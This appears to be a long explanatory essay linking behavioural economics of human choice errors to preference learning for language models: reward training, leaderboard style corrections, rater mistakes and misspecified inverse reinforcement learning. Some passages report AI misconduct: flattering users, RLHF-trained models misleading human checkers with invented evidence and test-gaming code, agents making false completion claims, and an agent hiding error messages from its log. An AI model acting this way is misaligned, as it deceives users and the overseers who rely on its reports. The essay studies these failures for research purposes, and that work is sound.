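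Models differ in how they resolve such conflicts. When Ellis and Huang supplied instructions and evidence of behaviour that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49 percent. A developer who chooses between these models is therefore partly choosing, perhaps unintentionally, how much weight to give a client's statements relative to her behaviour.

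### Distortions in the training objective

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses prospect theory differently. It builds a distortion into the objective that developers use to train a language model. The method needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, so nobody has to compare pairs of answers. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give an answer since training began, and let $z$ be a reference point based on how far the model has shifted overall. The value of an answer is then

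$$v = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r-z)}}$$

if people labelled it good, and the same expression with $r$ and $z$ swapped if they labelled it bad. Training raises the average value, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens.

As in prospect theory, changes matter most near the reference point. If $\beta(r-z)$ rises from 0 to 1, the value of a good answer increases by 0.23, but a rise from 2 to 3 adds only 0.07. Developers can give bad answers more weight than good ones, which would imitate loss aversion, though the usual setting gives them equal weight. The method leaves out probability weighting.

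These distortions concern how people are assumed to value a model's answers, so training on them doesn't make the model cautious with anyone's money. But the method builds the distortion into its objective, whereas Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker estimate a distortion in order to remove it. If the curve describes how people perceive answers rather than how good the answers are, the objective is closer to choice utility than to welfare utility. The method may still be the more effective way to train a model, but experiments have to settle that, regardless of whether people ought to be loss-averse.

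### Risk profiles without people

Two studies from 2025 tried to give language models particular attitudes to risk. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) used 400 fictional people described by a language model. They first asked two small open models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, to classify each person's attitude to risk. Llama classified 94.5 percent of the women and 24.5 percent of the men as risk-averse. But when the models chose between gambles and certain sums on behalf of these people, the attitudes fitted to those choices hardly differed by sex or age.

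Liu and colleagues then trained the models to match each fictional person with statements that suited the model's own classification, such as a preference for safe investments. On new fictional people, the fitted attitudes mostly moved in the intended direction, but not far. For people whose descriptions made them cautious about both gains and losses, the trained Llama still gave a $100 loss only about 37 percent as much weight as a $100 gain. By its average fitted values, it would accept on their behalf a coin toss that paid $100 on heads and cost $240 on tails.

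*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which AI systems chose health plans for three invented clients with low, moderate and high tolerance for risk. GPT-5 matched the dataset's answer 89.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4 and an older kind of system that reasons from similar past cases each matched it 89.2 percent of the time. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme clients and weaker for the moderate one. Mainali and colleagues suspect that moderate caution is hard to describe without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes.

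Neither study shows that a model can learn a real person's attitude to risk, because the correct answers came from labels rather than from anyone's considered choices. Such labels can also mislabel a mistake as a taste. In the health insurance data, choosing a low premium with a high deductible is an example of high risk tolerance, so the woman who bought plan A because she overlooked her pharmacy bills might count as risk-tolerant. An AI adviser that learned this about her would keep recommending plans like A.

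A developer could guard against this by separately measuring her attitude to risk, using gambles whose odds and payments are clearly stated, as Ellis and Huang did. If she is cautious about those gambles but still buys plan A, a liking for risk is a poor explanation of her purchase, and the adviser should check whether she knows what she will pay at the pharmacy.

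## Applying the same corrections to human feedback on language models

A person comparing two answers from a language model is in a similar position to someone choosing a drug plan. She can see at once how long each answer is, whether it has headings and bullet points, how confident it sounds and whether it flatters her. These features resemble a plan's premium. A false statement or a bug in a program resembles a pharmacy bill, because it harms her only when she relies on the answer. A rare but serious failure, such as a dangerous dose in an otherwise good medical answer, resembles the variance in a plan's costs.

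Comparing raters to Medicare enrollees is only an analogy. Enrollees pay their own pharmacy bills, but paid raters don't have to run the programs they approve. Abaluck and Gruber could also calculate what each plan would have cost each person, whereas nobody can make a comparable calculation for most of a language model's answers. Still, if raters give too much weight to what they notice first, a model trained on their judgements may learn to write long, confident answers without making fewer mistakes.

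### Estimating the weight of length and removing it

Abaluck and Gruber removed the weight that buyers gave to deductibles. Leaderboards that rank language models correct for style in the same way, by estimating how much length and formatting sway the judge and then removing that influence.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for a bias toward long answers in AlpacaEval, an automated test of language models. A model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the model's answer to each is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The judge favored longer answers even when the baseline was compared with itself. The baseline's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 percent when the prompt asked for as much detail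 as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when the prompt asked for concise answers.

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logit model in which model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-v})$, where

$$v = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x.$$

The first term is the difference in general strength. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and the tanh function gives each additional word less effect as the gap grows. The third term adjusts for the difficulty $d_x$ of the instruction. Deleting the second term and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

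After the correction, the baseline's win rate stayed between 41.9 and 51.6 percent when it was asked for longer or shorter answers. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and moved up 20 places. The ranking also came closer to one based on human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. This suggests the automated judge gave length more weight than people do, but people may also give it too much.

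The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website (now called Arena) whose visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added style to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + w \cdot z)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $w$ gives the weight of each difference. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two answers' values and then put on a common scale, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520.

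Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models were equally strong, a one-unit difference in the length measure would therefore raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. The published scores keep $\beta$ and leave out $w \cdot z$. With this correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

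Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a strong association between an answer's length and how often users of the company's chat application preferred it. An answer won 20 percent of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something else about slow answers might explain the result. If that is right, the preference for slower answers is a good candidate for a mistake, since hardly anyone wants to wait for its own sake.

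Arena added emoji and tone to its analysis in 2025, after noticing that newer models were more emotionally expressive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that lost places after the correction. Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters, according to a statement by Arena on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. A developer who stops rewarding length may therefore get a model that uses more emoji instead.

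Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as part of the rating model, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the web search leaderboard went back to uncorrected scores by default, because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study how. In May 2026 Arena began correcting some of its votes for two other biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for position is easy to defend, since nobody benefits from an answer being on the left. Correcting for the company preference is more debatable, because a user may reasonably want the conversation to continue in the same manner.

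### What else the correction removes

Deleting the weight on deductibles was defensible because the cost calculator had already counted them. Leaderboards have no such separate measure of quality, so an analyst has to use the same votes to estimate both how good an answer is and how much its length swayed the voter. If longer answers are also better, the weight on length will include some of their quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right.

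Suppose that raters give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.5. Answer X is 0.5 units less accurate than answer Y and one unit longer. The difference in choice utility is −0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so X wins 52 percent of comparisons. If the analyst sets the weight on length to zero, the difference becomes −0.4 and X would win only 40 percent. After this correction, a reward model would score Y higher than X, so training would encourage answers like Y.

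Whether that is an improvement depends on why raters liked the longer answer. The table adds two other possibilities:

| Assumption about the raters | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | X's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge correctly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 52% |
| Length is worthless to them | 0.8 | 0 | 40% |
| Part of the length is useful explanation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 48% |
| Length is worthless and they notice half of any gap in accuracy | 1.6 | 0 | 31% |

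All four rows fit the same votes. They differ only in what the analyst assumes about the raters, as the rival accounts of plan A did.

Formatting and tone can be useful too. Headings help someone looking for one fact in a long answer. Arena also found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to "roast" them. A correction that penalized rudeness equally everywhere would lower a model's score for doing what those users wanted. The dispute over brand effects in Medicare arose for the same reason: what looks like a bias may be something people value.

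Rewarding a different style can also change a model's other behavior. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites research in which training a model on superficial features of style weakened its safety guardrails. A developer who trains on a length-corrected reward should therefore check the accuracy and safety of the model's answers as well as their length.

### Why accuracy has no correct weight

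Equal weighting, the most persuasive of the Medicare restrictions, does not apply here because accuracy and length have no common unit like the dollar, and the idea of a good answer does not determine how many words a factual error is worth. In the example, measuring length in units half as large would halve its weight from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing anyone's behaviour.

The analyst can therefore remove a feature that should not count, but can't tell from a general principle whether raters give accuracy enough weight. If raters notice only half of the difference in accuracy, removing the weight on length leaves the larger error uncorrected, and X would win 40 percent of the time when it should win 31 percent.

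For some tasks, an analyst could measure losses in time instead of dollars. Suppose that a longer programming answer takes an extra minute to read and is 10 percentage points more likely to contain a bug that takes 30 minutes to fix. The added risk means an average of three more minutes of debugging, so the user loses four minutes on average by choosing the longer answer, unless its explanations save her at least that much. An analyst could reasonably insist that a minute spent reading and a minute spent debugging count equally. But this works only for errors that the user finds and can fix. If she acts on bad medical advice, the time she spent reading it hardly matters compared with the harm.

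The restriction that people should dislike variance also makes sense for answers, but pairwise votes are a poor way to apply it. A vote records which answer is better but not by how much, so a model loses one vote for a catastrophic answer, just as it does for a slightly clumsy one. Suppose a model normally wins 55 percent of comparisons, and then one in 200 of its answers starts to contain a dangerous error that raters always notice and reject. Its win rate falls only to 54.7 percent. Even if the 55 percent were known exactly, it would take about 130,000 votes for the drop to equal two standard errors. In practice raters would miss some of the errors, making the drop even smaller.

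### How raters misjudge answers

Experiments can test whether raters make such mistakes, at least where someone can establish which answers are right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. A second group marked each text for ten types of error, such as false statements, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A regression of the first group's scores on the second group's error marks showed how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

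This regression alone doesn't prove that raters undervalue the truth, because accuracy has no correct weight, and a refusal may really be worse than a minor factual error. But a second experiment found errors that crowdworkers had missed. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or very assertively, and collected judgements of 1,500 answers. They also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than these checks found, and the shortfall was greatest in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer.

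The researchers who ran the experiment did the careful checking themselves, so their judgements are not independent of its hypothesis. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it creates a problem for style control. An analyst could estimate the weight on confidence and remove it if raters simply liked confident answers, but if confidence makes them overlook errors, it also changes the weight on accuracy. For example, an error might lower a hesitant answer's score by 0.8 and a confident answer's by only 0.4, and removing a separate term for confidence would not correct that difference.

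In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Brevity and bad grammar are visible without checking, so we would expect this pattern if raters overweight what they see first.

Training can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two models' answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, which 35 people checked with three minutes per question. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

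Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with one based on ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated what their students checked. They report these results:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
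|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. Each question had two possible answers, so a coin toss would be wrong half the time, and people judging the model after training were wrong more often than that. They were trying as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

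Style control, such as adjusting for length and bullet points, would not correct for most of the ways the trained models misled people, because it does not measure them. The models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests students usually tried.

The experiment used small models with about seven billion parameters, and its time limits were short. The result for programs is also less certain than the others because it depends on ten students and a reward that did not come directly from people. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often, which supports their view that the flawed reward caused the damage. The size of the effect could be quite different in today's much larger models, which developers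 also train on tasks with checkable results.

### Flattery

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that optimising a model for human preferences can make it tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth, a habit called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

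Flattery is harder to remove than length. The analyst can't set the weight on agreement to zero, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. Arena's measure of tone doesn't solve this, since an answer can endorse a false belief in neutral language. A better restriction would be that agreement with the rater's opinion should not matter among equally accurate answers. A developer could test this by showing the same answers to people with opposite opinions. If each group prefers the answer that takes its side, the preference depends at least partly on who is reading. On questions of fact, the developer could then train only on judgements that both groups share, much as Goldin and Reck start from people whose choices do not depend on the frame. This would still fail where both groups hold the same false belief.

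### Raters who know more

Developers can try to collect better judgements instead of correcting poor ones afterwards. This follows Bernheim's approach of discarding choices that people made under a misunderstanding. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected group of trained raters who have a financial reason to be careful. Asking crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately from overall quality may not be enough. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters marked it as less factual as well as irrelevant, despite instructions to judge factuality on its own.

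Software can also help raters find errors. Wen and colleagues list several proposals:

- dividing a difficult task into smaller parts that a person can check
- generating tests for a program
- having a second model criticise the answer
- having two models debate it

They point out that researchers have seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. A rater who relies on a persuasive critic could also end up approving whatever the critic approves.

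The simplest aid to human judgement is more time. In the question-answering task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the experiment used unhurried judgement as the standard for hurried judgement. That standard is easy to accept for questions about what a passage says, but more time might leave people just as divided over how blunt a doctor should be.

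Another option is to observe what happens after someone uses an answer. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, partly by what users do next, such as downloading a file, trying again or expressing disapproval. These signals are closer to the pharmacy bill, because a user who has run a program knows more about it than one who has only read it. In October 2026 Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Counting these failures directly avoids the problem that a disaster loses an agent only one vote.

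Even these measures can mislead. Arena's score for how well an agent responds to correction originally counted only whether the agent fixed mistakes the user pointed out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and agents that got things right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. A user may also download a file before discovering what is wrong with it.

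### Testing whether a correction serves users

A higher score under the corrected reward can't show that the correction helps, because the correction defines the score. A better test would start by varying style at random while keeping the content fixed, for example by showing some people an answer in plain paragraphs and others the same statements under headings. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of this kind for length and markdown. If the headings help readers find facts faster or remember them better, a correction that gives formatting no weight would remove something useful.

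The researchers would next show people pairs of answers, record their preferences, reveal every factual error and ask them to choose again. Someone who abandons the longer answer after learning of its errors probably made a mistake the first time. If she still prefers it, she may value its explanation, and the analyst has no good reason to override her. A comparison group would choose again without new information, to separate the effect of learning about errors from the effect of being asked twice.

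The decisive step is to train two assistants from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and randomly assign each user one of them for a month. Independent experts with plenty of time would check whether the assistants' programs worked and their factual claims were true, and the researchers would record how long users spent on each task. At the end, users would learn how often each assistant had been wrong, try both, and say which they would keep.

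The correction serves informed users if the corrected assistant makes fewer errors and they want to keep it. If it makes no fewer errors and users keep asking it to explain itself, the correction has mostly removed explanations they valued. A mixed result is quite likely, with programmers preferring the shorter answers and students the longer ones. A single weight on length would then be wrong for at least one group.

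A month-long trial could still miss the rarest failures. If experts check $n$ independent tasks and find no serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 tasks without finding one, so researchers would also need tests designed to provoke such failures.

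## What happens when the assumed model of human error is wrong

To correct for an error, an analyst has to assume how people make it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a graduate student to show that correcting for the wrong error can do its own harm. The student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights without sleep. An analyst who assumes that students always plan well would conclude that he wanted to lose sleep and be late. One who assumes that students care too much about the near future might conclude that he enjoys writing at night. Most likely he underestimated how long the paper would take. An AI assistant built on the assumption that he enjoys the writing might delete his draft so that he could write it again.

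### Building errors into the model

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, as in the logit model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argued that this assumption leads to wrong inferences about preferences when errors are systematic. If a woman smokes every day but wishes she could quit, a model may predict her next cigarette perfectly and still be wrong about what she values. Evans and his colleagues therefore modelled people who have false beliefs or discount the future inconsistently, and inferred their preferences, beliefs and biases together.

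A hyperbolic discounting model divides the value of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Suppose $k$ is 1 and each step takes a minute. Alice values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 24. The nearest doughnut shop is two minutes away and the café is five. When she sets out, the discounted value of the doughnut is 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and that of the meal is 24/6 = 4, so she heads for the café. Two minutes before the café, she passes another branch of the doughnut shop. The doughnut is now worth 10 to her and the meal only 24/3 = 8, so she goes in and buys a doughnut.

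If Alice is like this, we can infer from her lapse that the café is worth more than 20 to her, or she would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and less than 30, or she would have walked on. An analyst who allows only for random slips would take her detour as evidence that she wanted a doughnut.

But perhaps the walker didn't know about the nearer branch. When Evans and colleagues told people that she knew the area and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Without that background, people more often mentioned a false belief or a preference for the further branch.

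In another experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed. With so few judges, 54 percent is indistinguishable from an even split. The result suggests that people don't simply assume someone values most what she chooses most often. Because the walker was invented, we can't tell whether the judges or the model were right.

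### How a known error can help

An analyst can infer from Alice's lapse both a lower and an upper limit on what the café was worth to her. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that errors can quite often make behaviour more informative, as long as the analyst knows what kind of errors they are.

Suppose an adviser knows that his client prefers plan B to plan A but not by how much. A client who never errs buys B every time. A client who follows the logit model, with each $100 of advantage adding 0.5 to utility, buys it more often the better it is:

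| B's advantage | Client who never errs buys B | Client who makes random slips buys B |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100% | 52% |
| $200 | 100% | 73% |
| $600 | 100% | 95% |

If the adviser sees enough choices, he can work out B's advantage from how often the erratic client buys B, but he learns nothing more from the perfect client as long as the menu stays the same. If he could raise B's premium, the perfect client would also reveal her valuation by switching to A once the increase exceeded B's advantage.

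The adviser's inference also depends on knowing how erratic the client is. If he thinks each $100 adds only 0.25 to her utility, and she chooses B 73 percent of the time, he will conclude that B's advantage is $400 rather than $200.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small artificial tasks with enough data, seven of the eight errors, at some strength, made it easier to infer what people wanted than perfect rationality did. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic, and the analyst had to infer which of four weights she gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way whatever her weight, so the analyst could only guess. When she planned three steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed made her overtake by leaving the road. This raised the geometric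 average of the probability the analyst gave to the true weight from about 25 to about 50 percent.

In the same study, an analyst who treated systematic errors as random slips could end up with a worse estimate of people's values than one who ignored their behaviour and kept his initial guess. An analyst who knew the kind of error but not its strength often made much better inferences than one who assumed random slips.

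Chan and colleagues used simulations because there is no independent record of what real people want to check inferences against. Each simulated person had one well-defined error, whereas a real person may be short-sighted, optimistic and wrong about probabilities all at once. The results are therefore better evidence that a wrong model of error can harm inference than that real people's errors will improve it.

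### Learning the errors from data

An analyst who doesn't know how people err could try to learn this from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. They tried one version of the method in which the analyst knows what people want in some of the tasks, and another in which the analyst assumes that people choose almost optimally.

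Insurance could provide tasks where the right choice is known. Some employees chose dominated plans, which left them worse off than another available plan would have, whatever claims they made. An analyst could learn from these mistakes how people misjudge deductibles, then allow for the same error when inferring values from other choices. This would fail if people misjudged deductibles differently when offered different sets of plans.

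Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who moved around small grids to reach rewards. A neural network learned to imitate how the people planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the people did. They scored the inferred rewards by the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing them.

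For comparison, they also used an exact planning algorithm that assumed people planned almost perfectly. Averaging their results over six kinds of simulated person, one of whom planned perfectly and five of whom had a systematic bias, gives:

| Method | Without random slips | With random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm that assumes good planning | 96% | 48% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
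| Network that starts from near-optimal planning | 87% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That holds for people who made no random slips, because even biased people usually reached the best square in the end, and an analyst who wrongly assumed they planned well could still identify it. But when people also slipped at random, the exact algorithm often treated the slips as evidence of what they wanted, and learning the biases worked much better.

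Starting from near-optimal planning was essential, because a network that learned the biases and the rewards together without that start scored only 3 percent. But when the walls changed, the same network correctly predicted 72 percent of the moves of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64 percent when it had the near-optimal start.

Predicting people's choices well is poor evidence that a model has separated their values from their errors. This also applies to current language models, such as the one that predicted people's lottery choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

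The assumption that people plan in the same way also fails if they learn from experience. Suppose buyers choose plan A 55 percent of the time at first and 27 percent of the time once they understand pharmacy bills. An analyst who pools equal numbers of early and late choices will find that buyers chose A 41 percent of the time. If each $100 adds 0.5 to utility, he will estimate B's advantage at $73, but the later choices correctly imply $200.

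Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study this problem mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). In one version, the learner's choices approach the logit model over time. In the other, the learner has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. To use such a method on Medicare purchases, an analyst would have to assume that enrollees learn, a point on which Abaluck and Gruber disagree with their critics.

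### When a small error in the model stays small

Even a slightly wrong model of human error can lead to a very wrong inference about what a person values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for choices on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices, they can describe a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one.

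Hong and colleagues give a hypothetical person an exaggerated liking for exactly the choices in the dataset and for nothing on either side of them. Those choices take up a tiny part of the scale, so her behaviour as a whole hardly changes, but the analyst sees only those choices. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, and that even she would rarely produce such an unrepresentative dataset.

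They also prove a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Let $D$ be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit what she does. Then, averaging over possible datasets,

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

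The constant $c$ measures how strongly an observed choice counts against the wrong parameters. The theorem requires $c$ to be above zero everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity. This condition fails if a choice is likely at low and high values of a parameter but unlikely in between. In an example from Hong and colleagues, moving up in a maze is the best move when an unknown reward is small or large, but not when it is moderate.

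The logit model shows why $c$ matters. Suppose an unmodelled habit makes people choose plan B half a percentage point more often. If this raises B's share from 50 to 50.5 percent, the analyst overstates the difference in utility by 0.02. If it raises B's share from 99 to 99.5 percent, the analyst overstates the difference by 0.70, which is 35 times as much. The same small error in the model therefore distorts the estimated strength of a preference much more when people almost always make the same choice.

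Hong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a wrong discount factor can change behaviour, but the limit can be too high to be useful. In a maze like theirs, with five possible moves and a largest reward of 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.98 for 0.97 gives a limit of 500 for $D$, which is too high to rule anything out. In their simulations, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model improved, which is more reassuring.

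Hong and colleagues found the same with human data. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and they often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers pooled the attempts, trained a program to imitate them, and tried to infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. As they changed the assumed pilot from an almost perfect one to one more like the human players, the inferred position became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the pad's position was the only unknown, and inferring people's values involves many more.

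### When a small error in the model becomes large

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong models of human choice still give the right answer when data are unlimited. They found that a model assuming perfect choices tolerates no error.

The logit model is more tolerant and will identify the best course of action as long as, in every situation, people choose the best option more often than any other. The purchases of plan A violate this condition, since more than half of buyers choose A even though B is $200 better. If the model has to rank every course of action correctly, the analyst can safely be wrong only about how erratic people are. The adviser who mistook a $200 advantage for $400 would therefore still rank the plans correctly if all his other estimates were also double their true values.

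Assuming the wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose the analyst thinks that a unit of reward next year is worth 0.90 today. A reward function might then include a loss of 90 for starting some project and a gain of 100 a year later. These cancel out under his assumed discount factor, so including them doesn't change the behaviour he predicts. The same is true of a loss of 90 million and a gain of 100 million, so he can't determine from his data whether to include them. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the larger pair is worth a million. The analyst may therefore infer a reward function with a huge term that he considers harmless but that would dominate any decision made with the correct discount factor.

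Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of such errors as a distance between reward functions. The distance runs from 0, when two reward functions rank every course of action the same way, to 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor or in the analyst's assumptions about where actions lead, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5.

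They also prove that a small change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in the reward function. If a woman gets a reward of 0.01 from plan A and −0.01 from plan B, the logit model predicts that she will choose A 50.5 percent of the time. If the rewards are swapped, she prefers B, but the predicted frequency of choosing A only falls to 49.5 percent.

By Hong and colleagues' measure, these two reward functions are very close. Skalse and Abate object that a good measure should reflect whether it is safe to act on one function when the other is true. How much this matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. An adviser who gets the sign wrong does the woman almost no harm, because she hardly cares which plan she has. But if a developer trains a powerful system to maximize the inferred reward, the sign may matter more than the size.

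The two teams also make different assumptions about what the analyst already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the behaviour best, and their experiments had a single unknown number. These conditions exclude reward functions with enormous gains and losses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function unless something rules it out, and acknowledge that a narrower set may remove some of their worst cases. The narrower set must then contain the true reward function.

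Restricting which preferences people can have helps separate values from errors, and it can also limit the harm from a wrong model of human error. An analyst who assumes that buyers care only about a drug plan's cost, risk and quality can't conclude that a buyer has a hidden liking for the plan worth millions. He may still misjudge how much she neglects pharmacy bills, but each mistake affects only a few weights in his estimate of her preferences. If the restriction is false, though, even a perfect model of her errors won't give him her true values.

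### Options the person never considered

The analyst also has to assume which options people had in mind. Suppose buyers weigh every dollar correctly, so those who compare plans A and B choose A 27 percent of the time. But 60 percent of buyers look only at the first page of a website, which lists A but not B, and all of them buy A. A's share is then 71 percent. An analyst who thinks everyone compared the two plans will conclude that A is worth $177 more to buyers than B, when B is actually worth $200 more.

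Other mistakes about the options do little harm. If he wrongly thinks that buyers also considered a plan costing $3,000, his estimates will hardly change, because under the model almost nobody would have bought it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) likewise found that the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Some kinds neither help nor harm on average, while others can be disastrous.

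The Oregon employees who switched to a health plan listed near their old one may never have looked at the rest of the list. Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on answers people write. A writer can choose only among answers she is able to produce. If she submits a rough argument because she couldn't find a rigorous proof, a developer who assumes she could have written either will infer she prefers rough arguments.

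### Raters who see only part of what a system did

A rater may consider both options and still lack important information about them, like the students who had too little time to check programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Lang and colleagues (2024) model this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can discard error messages before they reach the log. A rater who sees a log without errors has to guess whether the installation worked or the agent hid a failure.

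In the model, the rater sees $o$, such as a clean log, and gives probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each sequence of events $s$ that could have produced it. If $G(s)$ is the total reward from those events, she judges what she sees by

$$\hat G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

Her votes then follow the logit model with utility replaced by $\hat G$, the reward she believes the agent earned. This may differ from the reward it actually earned.

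Suppose a successful installation is worth 2 to her, and a failed one is worth 0 whether or not the agent hides the failure. When she sees a clean log, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the installation worked, so a clean log is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 to her. She prefers it to a log with visible errors 86 percent of the time.

A developer who forgets that she can't see everything will give a reward of 1.8 to both a success and a hidden failure, and 0 to a visible failure. Training will then encourage the agent to hide the errors whenever it can't install the software.

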